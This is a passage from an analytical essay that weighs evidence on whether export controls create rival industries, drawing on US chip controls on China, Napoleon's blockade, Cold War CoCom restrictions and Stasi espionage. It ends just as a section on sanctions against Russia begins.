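Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, prefers to keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. On this view, a lab that buys Nvidia's chips writes its code for them, which makes switching later expensive. Its purchases also help pay for Nvidia's next design and leave Huawei with fewer customers to learn from. René Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, has warned that controls force "other ecosystems to grow up", a remark quoted in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*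 (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

Lost sales matter because chip companies have to spend heavily before they sell any chips, as the Washington think tank ITIF explains in *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023). Suppose a company spends $2 billion designing a chip, then makes each one for $5,000 and sells it for $10,000. If it sells a million, it has $3 billion left for research and shareholders. If controls cut those sales by a fifth, it has $2 billion left, a third less. It loses much less when chips are scarce and other customers want the 200,000 it can't export.

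*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), another ITIF paper, estimates that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year after a complete break with China, a hypothetical scenario far broader than the existing controls. In the model, most of the initial gains go to companies in countries friendly to the United States. South Korean companies gain $21 billion of sales, and European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies gain between $12 billion and $15 billion each. Chinese chipmakers gain only about $9 billion.

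CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, traces China's drive to end its dependence to a 2006 plan and to detailed targets from 2015. Those targets came three years before Washington barred sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. Allen argues that if the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards, because it would not expect the offer to last.

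For decades, though, Chinese companies were reluctant to buy Chinese chips despite pressure from Beijing, because foreign ones were generally better, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell. They relied on foreign chips as long as the supply seemed safe. After the ZTE ban, the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its production, although no significant American control applied to YMTC yet. When Washington approved sales of the H200 in 2026, the Chinese government encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary".

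Dependence is therefore hard to use as leverage, because the United States must credibly threaten to stop supplies, and each threat gives buyers another reason to switch suppliers. Huang's aim was probably realistic in 2017. By 2026, renewed sales might slow the move to Chinese chips but are unlikely to reverse it.

### Cotton spinning under Napoleon's blockade

The clearest evidence that cutting off imports can create a lasting industry comes from Napoleon's 1806 ban on British goods in continental Europe. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used the ban to test the infant-industry argument, which holds that an industry too weak to compete with imports can become competitive if sheltered for a few years.

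She studied mechanised cotton spinning. The British had invented the machines, and in 1790 they had about 18,000 spinning jennies, while France had 900. When the blockade began, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London.

The blockade leaked more in the south than in the north. French troops could close most of the North Sea coast, but the British navy controlled the Mediterranean, and smugglers brought yarn in through Gibraltar, Malta and Spain. British yarn reached southern France by much the same routes as before, while yarn for the north had to take a longer route. Juhász reconstructed the routes from ship movements reported in a London shipping newspaper. She counted a kilometre at sea as 0.15 kilometres on land, because sea transport was cheaper. By this measure, the average effective distance from London to a French department (an administrative district)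 rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres.

She then used difference-in-differences to compare the growth of spinning between 1803 and 1812 in departments where the distance had risen a lot and departments where it had risen less. Capacity across the French Empire grew from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million, and it grew most where British yarn had become hardest to get. The predicted difference in growth between a department at the 75th percentile of the increase in distance and one at the 25th was about as large as the average department's whole capacity in 1812. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which faced less British competition, showed no such pattern, so a general boom in the north is an unlikely explanation.

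The effect outlasted the war. Each extra spindle that a region had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three more in 1840 and five or six in 1887. French cotton exports also grew substantially after the war, although tariffs still protected the home market.

The blockade protected French spinners even though it leaked. Smuggled yarn still reached the north, but at a higher price, which had much the same effect as a tariff. An export control that only raises the target's costs can therefore still help the target's own producers.

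The other is that Britain had its own export control, which until 1843 banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Before the blockade, France could buy British yarn but not British machines, and it mechanised very slowly despite industrial spies, subsidies and recruited English mechanics. It mechanised quickly once the blockade made yarn scarce too. If yarn stands for AI chips and spinning machines for the tools that make chips, this favours selling the chips and withholding the tools.

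The comparison is loose. Spinning machines were cheap and mostly worked by hand, and French mechanics could build them, whereas advanced chipmaking tools are among the most complicated machines in the world. In an interview with Smith (2018), *Testing the infant-industry argument*, Juhász cautioned against applying her result to the present. She said multinational companies now move technology and people much more easily, so countries may catch up faster than France could. She also said the argument works only for countries behind the technological frontier. China is still behind it in chipmaking.

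Her method also can't show how much spinning France as a whole would have done without the blockade, because it compares French regions with each other. Some mills in the south went bankrupt while the north was booming, and part of the northern growth may have just replaced their output.

### Chinese firms after American controls

Huawei is the usual modern example of controls creating an industry. ITIF (2025) argues that controls sped up the development of Huawei's Ascend chips by forcing the company to move production from Taiwan to mainland China, which it did within about two years. But many of the dies for a later Ascend chip reportedly still came from Taiwan, so part of that progress came from leakage. Studies of many firms are a better guide, but their findings conflict.

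Liu and colleagues studied a 2007 rule that required American exporters to get a licence for certain goods if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use in China. Officials had proposed to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 before the rule took effect. The researchers used Chinese firms that had imported only the dropped goods as a comparison group. Relative to those firms, importers of the controlled goods cut their purchases of them from the United States by 89.5 percent. Their purchases from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the lost American supply.

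The same firms raised their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patenting in technologies related to the controlled goods, though the increase was only 0.07 applications per firm a year. These increases are strong evidence that controls can lead firms to do more research, but some of the results are fragile. When the researchers matched each affected firm with a similar unaffected one, the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Their records of who supplied whom begin in 2014, so they omit suppliers that tried to replace American goods and went out of business before then. The affected importers' sales also fell by 3.4 percent, and the study does not establish whether the extra research made firms more productive.

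*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found the opposite effect for Chinese firms on the Entity List. Their patent applications fell by 9.9 percent, or by 14 percent when adjusted for quality using citations from later patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed firms without such partners filed more patents than before, and so did firms in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones.

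Both results can be true. A firm that can no longer buy a part has a reason to develop one, but it is less able to do so if it also loses its research partners. If that explains the difference, controls that cover expertise as well as goods should lead to less new industry than controls on goods alone.

Estimates of research spending after a listing also conflict. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that listing raised the research intensity of Chinese manufacturers by 16.58 percent in the following year, partly through government subsidies. A Chinese study of nearly 1,000 firms, described by Chen in *US sanctions boost China's R&D investment and output in some hi-tech fields*, found that research investment rose by 52.9 percent but that innovation became more expensive. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in research spending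 or intensity between 2015 and 2022.

Research intensity is an unreliable measure here because it usually means research spending divided by sales, and sales fall after a listing. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) estimate in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that listing cut firms' revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent. If a firm loses 58 percent of its revenue and halves its research spending, its research intensity still rises by 19 percent. The firms in their sample shrank but showed no clear sign of approaching bankruptcy. Some may also have moved business to unlisted related companies, which would not be visible in the data.

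There is less evidence on productivity. Cao and colleagues cite work by Han and co-authors that found weaker performance among Chinese firms in sanctioned fields. Controls seem to make many Chinese firms and their suppliers try harder to innovate, while the firms directly hit by the controls shrink. Nobody has shown that the extra effort makes up for the lost technology.

### Chinese chipmaking tools

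Two CSIS reports disagree about whether controls helped Chinese makers of chipmaking tools. Shivakumar and his co-authors argue that they did. Before the controls tightened, Chinese toolmakers supplied only 10 to 15 percent of their home market. Their share rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, above the government's target of 30 percent. In etching and thin-film deposition, the steps that cut patterns into a wafer and add layers to it, the share reached 40 percent. Subsidies had existed for years, but on this account the toolmakers lacked willing customers until chipmakers faced the threat of being cut off from foreign tools.

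Allen compares industries and concludes instead that China made its fastest progress where the United States applied no controls. China now dominates production of solar cells and the equipment that makes them. Tesla's electric car factory in Shanghai helped develop Chinese suppliers that now also serve its competitors. Foreign toolmakers likewise trained Chinese chipmakers and sometimes did research for them, until the 2022 controls stopped such help for advanced chips. Allen also found that research spending at eight Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021.

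Shivakumar and his co-authors compare one industry before and after the controls, but government purchasing orders and demand for older kinds of chips also changed in those years. Allen compares industries with and without controls, but solar equipment is much simpler than chipmaking equipment, so China might have mastered it sooner anyway, as he acknowledges. Neither report can isolate the effect of the controls, because neither has a comparison group of Chinese toolmakers with the same subsidies and technical problems but no controls.

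Market share can also mislead, because the Chinese share can rise without Chinese companies selling more. If they keep selling 15 tools while foreign companies' sales fall from 85 to 28, the Chinese share rises from 15 to 35 percent. Foreign toolmakers' sales in China were still growing in 2024, but Allen attributes much of that growth to stockpiling, and the heads of two foreign toolmakers expected orders from China to fall soon. If those orders did fall in 2025, that alone would have raised the Chinese share.

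Still, the jump to 35 percent, which came after Allen's data end, is too large to ignore. The controls probably did speed up the use of Chinese tools for older chips, where Shivakumar and his co-authors think most of the gains occurred. The case that they did the same for advanced tools is much weaker. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing chip patterns, but the laboratory relied on former engineers and second-hand parts from ASML, the only company that sells such machines.

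### What controls cost American companies

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, measured what happened to American companies when the Commerce Department restricted sales to one of their Chinese customers, comparing these suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent. Their share prices fell by 2.5 percent more than expected from the market's movements, which cost 156 companies about $130 billion in market value.

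The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, possibly because they feared those customers would resell the goods to a listed firm. Over the next three years, the suppliers failed to replace the lost business at home or in friendly countries. But their investment in plant and equipment did not fall significantly, which is evidence against the claim that controls weaken suppliers in the long run.

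CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, examined research spending at 30 leading chip companies. He used their statements to investors to work out which ones the controls had affected. After the United States added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, affected and unaffected companies both raised research spending by about 30 percent compared with the two years before. After the October 2022 controls, the affected companies raised it by 68 percent and the others by 27 percent.

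This does not mean that controls encourage research, because the 2022 rules covered AI chips and the tools that make them, and so affected the companies that gained most from the AI boom. Their research might have grown by 80 percent without controls. Schumacher could not compare patents for this period because applications become public only after 18 months. His figures rule out a fall in research spending during the boom, but a slump in demand for AI chips would be a harder test.

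The cost also depends on how completely a control closes the market. Bai and Li (2026), in *Navigating Targeted Sanctions*, studied 545 American companies around Huawei's listing and found no significant average effect on suppliers' profitability. The listing left some trade open, and companies that began supplying Huawei afterwards had a return on assets 4 to 5 percentage points higher than comparable companies. These companies entered because they expected to profit, so others would not necessarily have done as well by entering. Leaving some trade open reduces the cost to American business, but it also gives the target more of what it wants.

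### Wider controls and reluctant allies

The share of American exports that fall under controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, according to *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper. The paper also found that companies affected by the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia sold less of the targeted goods there, as intended, but also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries.

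Controls spread partly because there is an obvious way around a narrow one. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and bought more from foreign companies that the controls did not cover. Among those foreign companies, the ones in countries allied with the United States gained the most revenue. The Dutch company ASML sold lithography machines to targeted Chinese firms for years before the Netherlands restricted the sales under American pressure.

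American companies found ways around the controls too. Some early rules covered only goods shipped from the United States, so toolmakers expanded their factories in Singapore and Malaysia. Allen compared the three largest American toolmakers' sales in China with exports of such tools from the United States. The ratio rose from 1.6 in 2021 to 3.1 in 2024, so the share shipped from the United States fell from roughly 63% to 32%. The controls had moved American jobs abroad while China still got many of the tools.

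In CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of Crosignani's co-authors argues that what matters is how American companies fare against foreign rivals, and that effective controls must therefore block non-American sources too. This reasonably answers the problem of lost sales, but it requires still wider controls and requires allied governments to give up business their companies have just won. Some companies are preparing for a split instead. A Japanese executive quoted by Allen planned separate supply chains for an American and a Chinese bloc, and some Chinese customers now require toolmakers to remove American citizens from the work.

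Allen concludes that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. A critic could use the same evidence to argue for fewer controls. The choice between strict controls and fewer controls depends on whether allies will join, because if the United States applies a strict control alone, sales mostly move to its allies.

### When induced growth cancels a delay

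A country's supply of a controlled good consists of what it imports and what it makes. Controls reduce the imports and may increase domestic production. The country is no worse off in a given year once:

extra domestic output caused by the controls ≥ imports lost because of the controls

Both sides of this condition must use the same unit of performance, such as H100-equivalents for chips.

Suppose that without export controls, a country would have 100 units of chips in the first year, 80 imported and 20 made domestically, and that both amounts would grow by 50 percent a year. Controls cut imports to 10 units a year. Domestic output responds by doubling every year, which is a very strong induced effect.

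| Year | Domestic output without controls | Domestic output with controls | Total supply without controls | Total supply with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 30 |
| 3 | 45 | 80 | 225 | 90 |
| 5 | 101 | 320 | 506 | 330 |
| 7 | 228 | 1,280 | 1,139 | 1,290 |

By the fifth year, domestic output is 16 times its starting level and more than three times what it would have been without controls. It would be fair to say that the controls had created an industry, but the country still has 35 percent fewer chips than it would have had without them. It catches up with the level it would have reached without controls in the seventh year, or in the eighth if the measure is all the chips it has obtained since the start. If the controls raise domestic growth only to 70 percent a year, it does not catch up until the fourteenth year.

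If the controls were meant to secure a lasting lead, they have failed once the target country catches up, which happens sooner if lost sales have also slowed the supplier's own progress.

To check the condition, analysts would need annual figures for working chips, weighted by performance, instead of market shares or patent counts. They would also need to know how many of those chips depend on foreign tools, stockpiled parts or smuggled memory, because production of those chips could still stop. The hardest part is estimating what domestic output would have been without the controls. One way is to compare products just above a control's technical threshold with products just below it, much as Liu and colleagues used the goods dropped from the 2007 rule for comparison. This would probably understate the effect, because companies also react to controls they fear but don't yet face, as YMTC's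 experience shows.

Sales in other countries would be a useful further test of whether Chinese chips and tools are competitive. High sales at home are weak evidence because Beijing can order Chinese companies to buy them, but it has much less influence over buyers abroad. Juhász looked at French cotton exports for a similar reason.

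## What the Cold War embargo did to Soviet technology

The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc lasted from 1949 to 1994, long enough for both its quick and slow effects to appear. As the embargo's designers had hoped, the bloc never caught up in computers and electronics. But central planning would have held the bloc back anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the lag the embargo caused.

### How CoCom worked

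The United States, Britain and France finished designing the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in November 1949. It rested on a gentlemen's agreement that may never have been written down, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. CoCom began work in January 1950 with seven members and had 15 by 1953, including Japan and most of NATO. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s. Decisions had to be unanimous but were not legally binding, and only national governments could punish violations. Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the restricted goods, did not join but cooperated informally.

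American money held the group together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. Under American law, countries that sold restricted goods to the East could lose their aid, but Washington never cut off aid for this reason. By 1955 that trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid.

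CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods with military uses. Members banned sales of the most sensitive industrial goods, limited the quantities of others, and allowed sales of the rest if the seller's government monitored how the buyer used them. The number of banned industrial items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 118 by July 1958 and was around 150 from the mid-1960s onwards.

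Members could also approve exceptions to the ban. The value of approved exceptions grew from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and computers made up most of it. In 1977 members approved 836 requests and rejected 31. The United States objected to 30 of those 31, although it had submitted more than 40 percent of the approved requests. Official counts for 1974 to 1977 range from 836 to 1,646 approvals a year. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives a higher figure of thousands a year for the détente period.

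An approval rate of 96 percent makes the embargo look weaker than it was, because exporters had little reason to request a sale that CoCom was sure to refuse. They also withdrew some large requests. Those withdrawn in 1976 were worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that members approved. But a sale's dollar value is a poor guide to its importance. The Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

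### Soviet acquisitions and the American lead

The embargo failed to cut the Soviet Union off completely from Western technology. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, set up a directorate in 1963 to acquire that technology, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents were working on this worldwide. Around 60 were based at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. American and West German firms also helped build the Soviet Union's most advanced chip factory.

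John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said in 1982 that about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services. This is a share of what got through, so it could rise even as the embargo reduced the total. Suppose the Soviet Union obtained 20 items through spies and 20 through legal sales. If CoCom then blocked two-thirds of the legal sales, the spies' share would rise from half to 75 percent, while the total fell from 40 items to about 27.

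The best-known estimate of delay comes from Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's work on export controls. In 1978 he estimated that the controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics. His figure covers the whole lead, only part of which came from the controls. If they accounted for half of it, they delayed Soviet electronics by one to two and a half years.

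Four years later the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. The Pentagon later used documents from a KGB source to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

The Pentagon's estimate is hard to reconcile with Mountain's, which put the American lead at no more than five years in 1978. Mountain was describing electronics more broadly. The Pentagon was also arguing for tighter controls at the time, so it had a reason to stress the damage from leaks. At the midpoints of the Pentagon's ranges, Soviet microelectronics advanced from the American level of 1964 to that of 1980 in ten years. If Soviet engineers would otherwise have stayed 11 years behind, the acquisitions gained them six years. If they would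 have narrowed the gap to eight years on their own, the gain was three.

The economist Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet imports of Western technology, was more cautious. He concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay them. His wording fits the evidence better than any of the figures in years, because none comes with an estimate of how fast Soviet technology would have advanced without the embargo.

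### The cost of the Iron Curtain

A leaky barrier can still make trade more expensive. *The economic consequences of geopolitical fragmentation* (Campos, Heid and Timini, 2024) estimates the size of the trade barrier between the two blocs in each year of the Cold War. It uses a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries will trade from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. Standard databases lacked many Soviet and East German figures, so the paper adds them from those countries' statistical yearbooks.

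Trade across the Iron Curtain was far below what the model predicted for ordinary foreign trade. The researchers expressed the shortfall as the tariff that would have had the same effect:

trade as a share of its normal level = (1 + tariff)^(−5.03)

The exponent is their assumption about how strongly trade responds to costs. The barrier peaked in 1951 at the equivalent of a 48 percent tariff, which would reduce trade to about a seventh of its normal level. By the 1970s and 1980s it had settled at around 25 percent, which would reduce trade to about a third. Other researchers had found that a war reduces trade between the countries fighting it about as much as a 40 percent tariff would, which is lower than the 1951 peak.

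The researchers also simulated a Europe without the barrier, letting prices and output adjust. In this simulation, trade between the blocs at the end of the Cold War would have been twice as large, and the barrier reduced consumption in the median Eastern country by nearly 1 percent a year. Western countries' losses were well below 1 percent, except in Iceland.

CoCom caused only part of this cost, because Eastern governments also monopolised foreign trade and used currencies that nobody could freely exchange, while Western governments restricted credit and imports. The study's Western bloc contains only European countries, so it leaves out trade with the United States and Japan. But the simulation also takes each country's technology as given, so it misses the main harm a technology embargo is meant to do, which is to slow the target's technical progress.

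The timing is further evidence that the overall trade barrier and the technology embargo were separate. Both eased in the later 1950s, but the barrier kept falling in the 1960s, when CoCom's list was no longer shrinking. The barrier was about as high in the decade from 1978 as in the decade before, although the United States pressed for tighter technology controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Trade between neutral countries and the East did become harder again in the early 1980s, when the United States was pressing the neutral countries to stop re-exporting Western goods.

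### What Western machinery was worth to Soviet industry

Another way to judge the embargo is by how much Soviet industry gained from the Western machines it did get. If those machines were no better than Soviet ones, denying Soviet industry more of them would have done little harm.

In the 1970s the economists Donald Green and Herbert Levine used a large computer model of the Soviet economy to estimate how much Western equipment contributed to Soviet growth. They concluded that it contributed far more than its small share of the capital stock would suggest. Weitzman (1979) used the same 1960 to 1975 data in *Technology Transfer to the USSR* and rejected their conclusion.

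Weitzman estimated a production function, an equation that relates output to capital, labour and technical progress. In his version, Soviet output Y depends on:

Y = F(time, Kd + w × Ki, L)

Kd is capital from the Soviet Union and other non-Western countries, Ki is capital imported from the West, and L is labour. The weight w measures how productive Western capital is relative to the rest. A rouble of Western machinery adds as much output as a rouble of Soviet machinery if w is 1, and ten times as much if w is 10.

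Weitzman tested several forms of the equation on industry as a whole and separately on chemicals, petroleum and machine building. The data were consistent with a w of 1 in every test except one equation for chemicals, which put w between 3 and 168. He dismissed that result because other equations fitted the industry better and because this one implied that adding capital reduced output. He concluded that the data showed no detectable influence of Western technology on the Soviet economy.

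However, the data were also consistent with very large effects. For industry as a whole, the narrowest 95 percent confidence interval for w ran from −24 to 10, so Western machines could have been ten times as productive as Soviet ones or reduced output. Two other equations gave a range from −48 to 1,000, where 1,000 was the highest value Weitzman tested.

The range is so wide because Western machines made up a small and nearly constant share of Soviet industrial capital, 1.7 percent in 1960 and 1.9 percent in 1975. When the share hardly changes, total capital grows at almost the same rate whatever w is. In Weitzman's figures, capital grew by about 9.5 percent a year if w is 1 and by about 9.6 percent if w is 10. If capital accounts for a third of output, that difference adds only 0.03 percentage points to annual output growth, which is too little for any statistical test on 16 years of Soviet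 data to detect reliably.

Even a precise w of 1 would not show that the embargo did the Soviet Union no harm. The weight compares machines rouble for rouble, so if statisticians valued a Western lathe at three times the price of a Soviet one, a w of 1 means that the Western lathe did three times the work. The data also covered only the Western machines that exporters had been able to sell, and CoCom had held back the equipment it considered most valuable. Most importantly, the embargo was aimed at Soviet military power, and a machine tool that made a missile more accurate might add almost nothing to measured industrial output.

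Brada and Hoffman later objected that studies like Weitzman's, which compared the output of Western and Soviet machines, missed part of what imports contributed. They argued that Western machines had a "catalytic effect", making the Soviet workers and equipment around them more productive. Their own estimates for Soviet industry supported this.

Nove (1990), in *The Contribution of Imported Technology to Soviet Growth*, doubted that economists could answer the question except in the most general terms. That seems right for industry-wide data. Weitzman showed that Green and Levine's finding of a large effect was not secure, but could not show that the effect was small.

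### What East German spies recovered

The records of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, allow a better test because they log stolen information item by item. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used a Stasi database of 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants sent from the West between 1968 and 1989. Each entry gives the date, the source and keywords describing the contents. Glitz and Meyersson used the 2,000 most common keywords to match 151,627 of these items to 16 branches of industry. About two-thirds concerned computers and electronics.

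They then calculated total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital, for each industry in East and West Germany. They tested whether the productivity gap between the two countries narrowed over three years if East Germany had received more information, relative to its output, in the previous three. They accounted for lasting differences between industries, events that affected every industry in a given year, the size of the initial gap and each country's patent applications.

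In the 2017 working paper, an increase in stolen information of one standard deviation, or 1.4 items per million euros of output, narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points. The figure in the published version was 7.3, according to ITIF's summary.

The Stasi may have chosen its targets according to how it expected industries to perform. If it sent more spies into industries that were about to catch up anyway, the spies would seem more useful than they were. To address this, the researchers first used only the information that could be predicted from informants already active in 1970. Most informants had technical careers in particular companies, so the Stasi could not easily move them to another industry when its priorities changed. The researchers then looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps often because they had retired or changed jobs.

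Both methods gave larger effects than the original comparison, although the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also replaced East Germany with 18 other developed countries, which had received none of the Stasi's information. The stolen information did not narrow West Germany's productivity gap with any of them. The sample is small, with 16 industries over two decades, but these checks make the result much more convincing than any drawn from the Soviet machinery data.

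*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that without spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. In the earlier working paper's data, East German productivity was about 35 percent of West Germany's in 1989, so by this estimate it would have been about 30 percent without spying. The estimate is sensitive to the method, since the working paper put the reduction at only about 6 percent.

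This is an estimate of what leakage was worth to the target, not of what the embargo achieved. To see the difference, let A be East German productivity with no embargo, B its productivity with a leaky embargo, and C its productivity with an embargo that nobody could evade. The study estimates B − C. The embargo's actual effect was A − B, and the share of its possible effect that leakage cancelled was:

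share cancelled = (B − C) / (A − C)

Suppose East Germany reached 35 percent of West German productivity under the embargo, and would have reached only 30 percent if nothing had leaked. If it would have reached 40 percent without an embargo, leakage cancelled half of the embargo's possible effect. If it would have reached only 36 percent, leakage cancelled five-sixths. Nobody has a good estimate of how productive East Germany would have been without an embargo.

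Some of the stolen information would not have been for sale even without CoCom, because companies keep some trade secrets from every competitor. If spying had mainly replaced forbidden imports, it should have helped most in industries where East Germany imported far less than West Germany. The working paper found no such pattern.

The embargo did little to make this information expensive. The last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch put its annual operating budget in the late 1980s at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), a summary of the published study, gives the total return to spying as roughly 10 billion euros a year. The budget probably leaves out much of the true cost, such as the time engineers spent turning stolen documents into products, but it is still tiny next to the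 estimated return.

Most of the benefit came from a few items. The Stasi rated only 2.8 percent of the information it assessed as very valuable, and this group had by far the largest measured effect. Items rated average, two-thirds of those assessed, had no measurable effect. A count of leaks would therefore have been a poor guide to the damage, because an agency could have stopped 90 percent of the thefts and still achieved very little if it missed the most valuable ones.

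### Copied computers

Computers were among the most tightly controlled goods, and they offer the best evidence that the Soviet bloc had to make do with inferior goods. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010), a history of export controls and Soviet computing, describes a Soviet industry that was a real challenger to the West in the late 1950s. By 1967 Western computers were far superior, and that year the Soviet leadership decided to import and copy them instead of developing its own designs. It also abandoned much original research.

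Cappiello links this decision to a relaxation of the embargo. Only months earlier, the United States had agreed, under pressure from its allies, to license production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe. The prospect of buying foreign technology made costly domestic research look unnecessary. In her view, policies on both sides then widened the gap much more than anyone had expected.

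The opposite happened to French cotton spinning, which grew when Napoleon's blockade cut off British yarn. But the evidence that relaxing the embargo led the Soviets to copy is mostly the timing. Soviet computer makers were already well behind and struggled with mass production, so they might have turned to copying even under a stricter embargo.

The Stasi study adds some firmer evidence that access to foreign technology can weaken research at home. East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the working paper's simulation, East Germany still gained from spying overall. Without it, the country would have done more research of its own, but that would have made up for only about a quarter of the lost productivity.

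East Germany's spying did not close the gap in electronics, even though most of the stolen information concerned this industry. West German productivity in computers and electronics was about 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. Without spying, the 1989 figure would have been 6.6, according to the working paper. Spying slowed East Germany's relative decline in the field where the embargo was strictest, but the West was also advancing very fast there.

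### What the Soviet economy could absorb

After the Soviet Union obtained a technology, its engineers had to copy it and its factories had to adopt it. An embargo mainly lengthens the time it takes to obtain the technology. If copying a chip and putting it into production takes five years, a country that only copies will stay at least five years behind, even if it can buy every new chip on the day it goes on sale.

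East Germany's attempt to make a one-megabit memory chip shows how long the first step could take. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, a state-owned optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples. Informants delivered manufacturing information after 18 months and the chip's technology after 21. The company still had to learn to make the chip, and Western companies were already working on the next generation.

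The Soviet economy was especially bad at the later steps. Managers were judged on meeting production quotas, and installing new equipment could make them miss one. Few had competitors who would overtake them if they refused. Suppliers in other industries were hard to reach except through the planners. The managers of one chemical plant asked its British suppliers to rewrite an instruction to open a valve to specify using both hands and turning it three times counterclockwise. Hanson found that imported chemical plants had left the Soviet Union dependent on further imports, because Soviet industry did not learn to build its own.

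*Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that the Soviet Union's own economic system held it back more than CoCom did. The German figures lend this some support. East Germany was far behind in textiles and clothing as well as in electronics. CoCom's industrial list had no category for textiles, so a shortage of forbidden technology can hardly explain most of the gap in textiles and clothing. The same economic system ran the electronics industry, so it must account for part of the gap there too.

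The argument is weaker for the armed forces, which the embargo was meant to hold back. The Soviet military had first claim on money, equipment and the best engineers, and it was reasonably good at innovation. It could therefore use some technology that a civilian factory would have wasted, such as the machines that Toshiba and Kongsberg sold to a Leningrad shipyard. So the embargo may have mattered most in the sector that lacks good productivity statistics.

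A target country's ability to absorb technology affects the value of both leaks and successful controls. Suppose a country seeks 100 technologies and obtains 60 despite an embargo. If it can use only a fifth of what it gets, the leaks give it 12 useful technologies and the embargo denies it eight more that it could have used. If it can use four-fifths, the leaks give it 48 and the embargo denies it 32. With the same leakage, both the harm from the embargo and the value of the leaks are four times as large for the country that absorbs technology well.

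The Stasi study found that stolen information had its largest effect in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level, and no statistically significant effect where it was furthest behind. The estimated effect for the closest quarter of industries was 12 times that for the furthest quarter, probably because engineers in the closest industries were better able to use what the spies sent.

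*Hard Then, Harder Now* draws a pessimistic lesson for controls on China, whose companies have been much better than Soviet ones at absorbing foreign technology. They learned to make solar cells and batteries, and came to dominate the world market for both. Each leak will therefore probably do more damage than it did in the Soviet case. But controls on China could still achieve as much as CoCom did, because each technology that China fails to get should also set it back more. The setback will be smaller if the skills that help Chinese engineers use foreign technology also let them replace it quickly. CoCom offers little evidence on how quickly that can happen, because the Soviet Union was so poor at both using foreign technology and replacing it.

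## What the sanctions on Russia since 2022 show

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, 45 jurisdictions, including the United States, the EU and Japan, imposed sanctions on it. *Trade sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the goods Western countries banned from export made up 36 percent of Russia's prewar imports by value. China, Turkey and other large suppliers did not join, so the embargo leaked from the start.

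Economists can measure this embargo better than any earlier one. CoCom's lists changed gradually over decades, whereas most of the first EU measures were in place by mid-March 2022, so researchers can compare the months before and after. They also have Russian customs records of individual shipments, which give the product, brand, value, weight, seller and buyer. For 2022 alone, these records cover about 12 million imports by more than 74,000 firms. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics that year, but researchers can check the customs records against its trading partners' figures.

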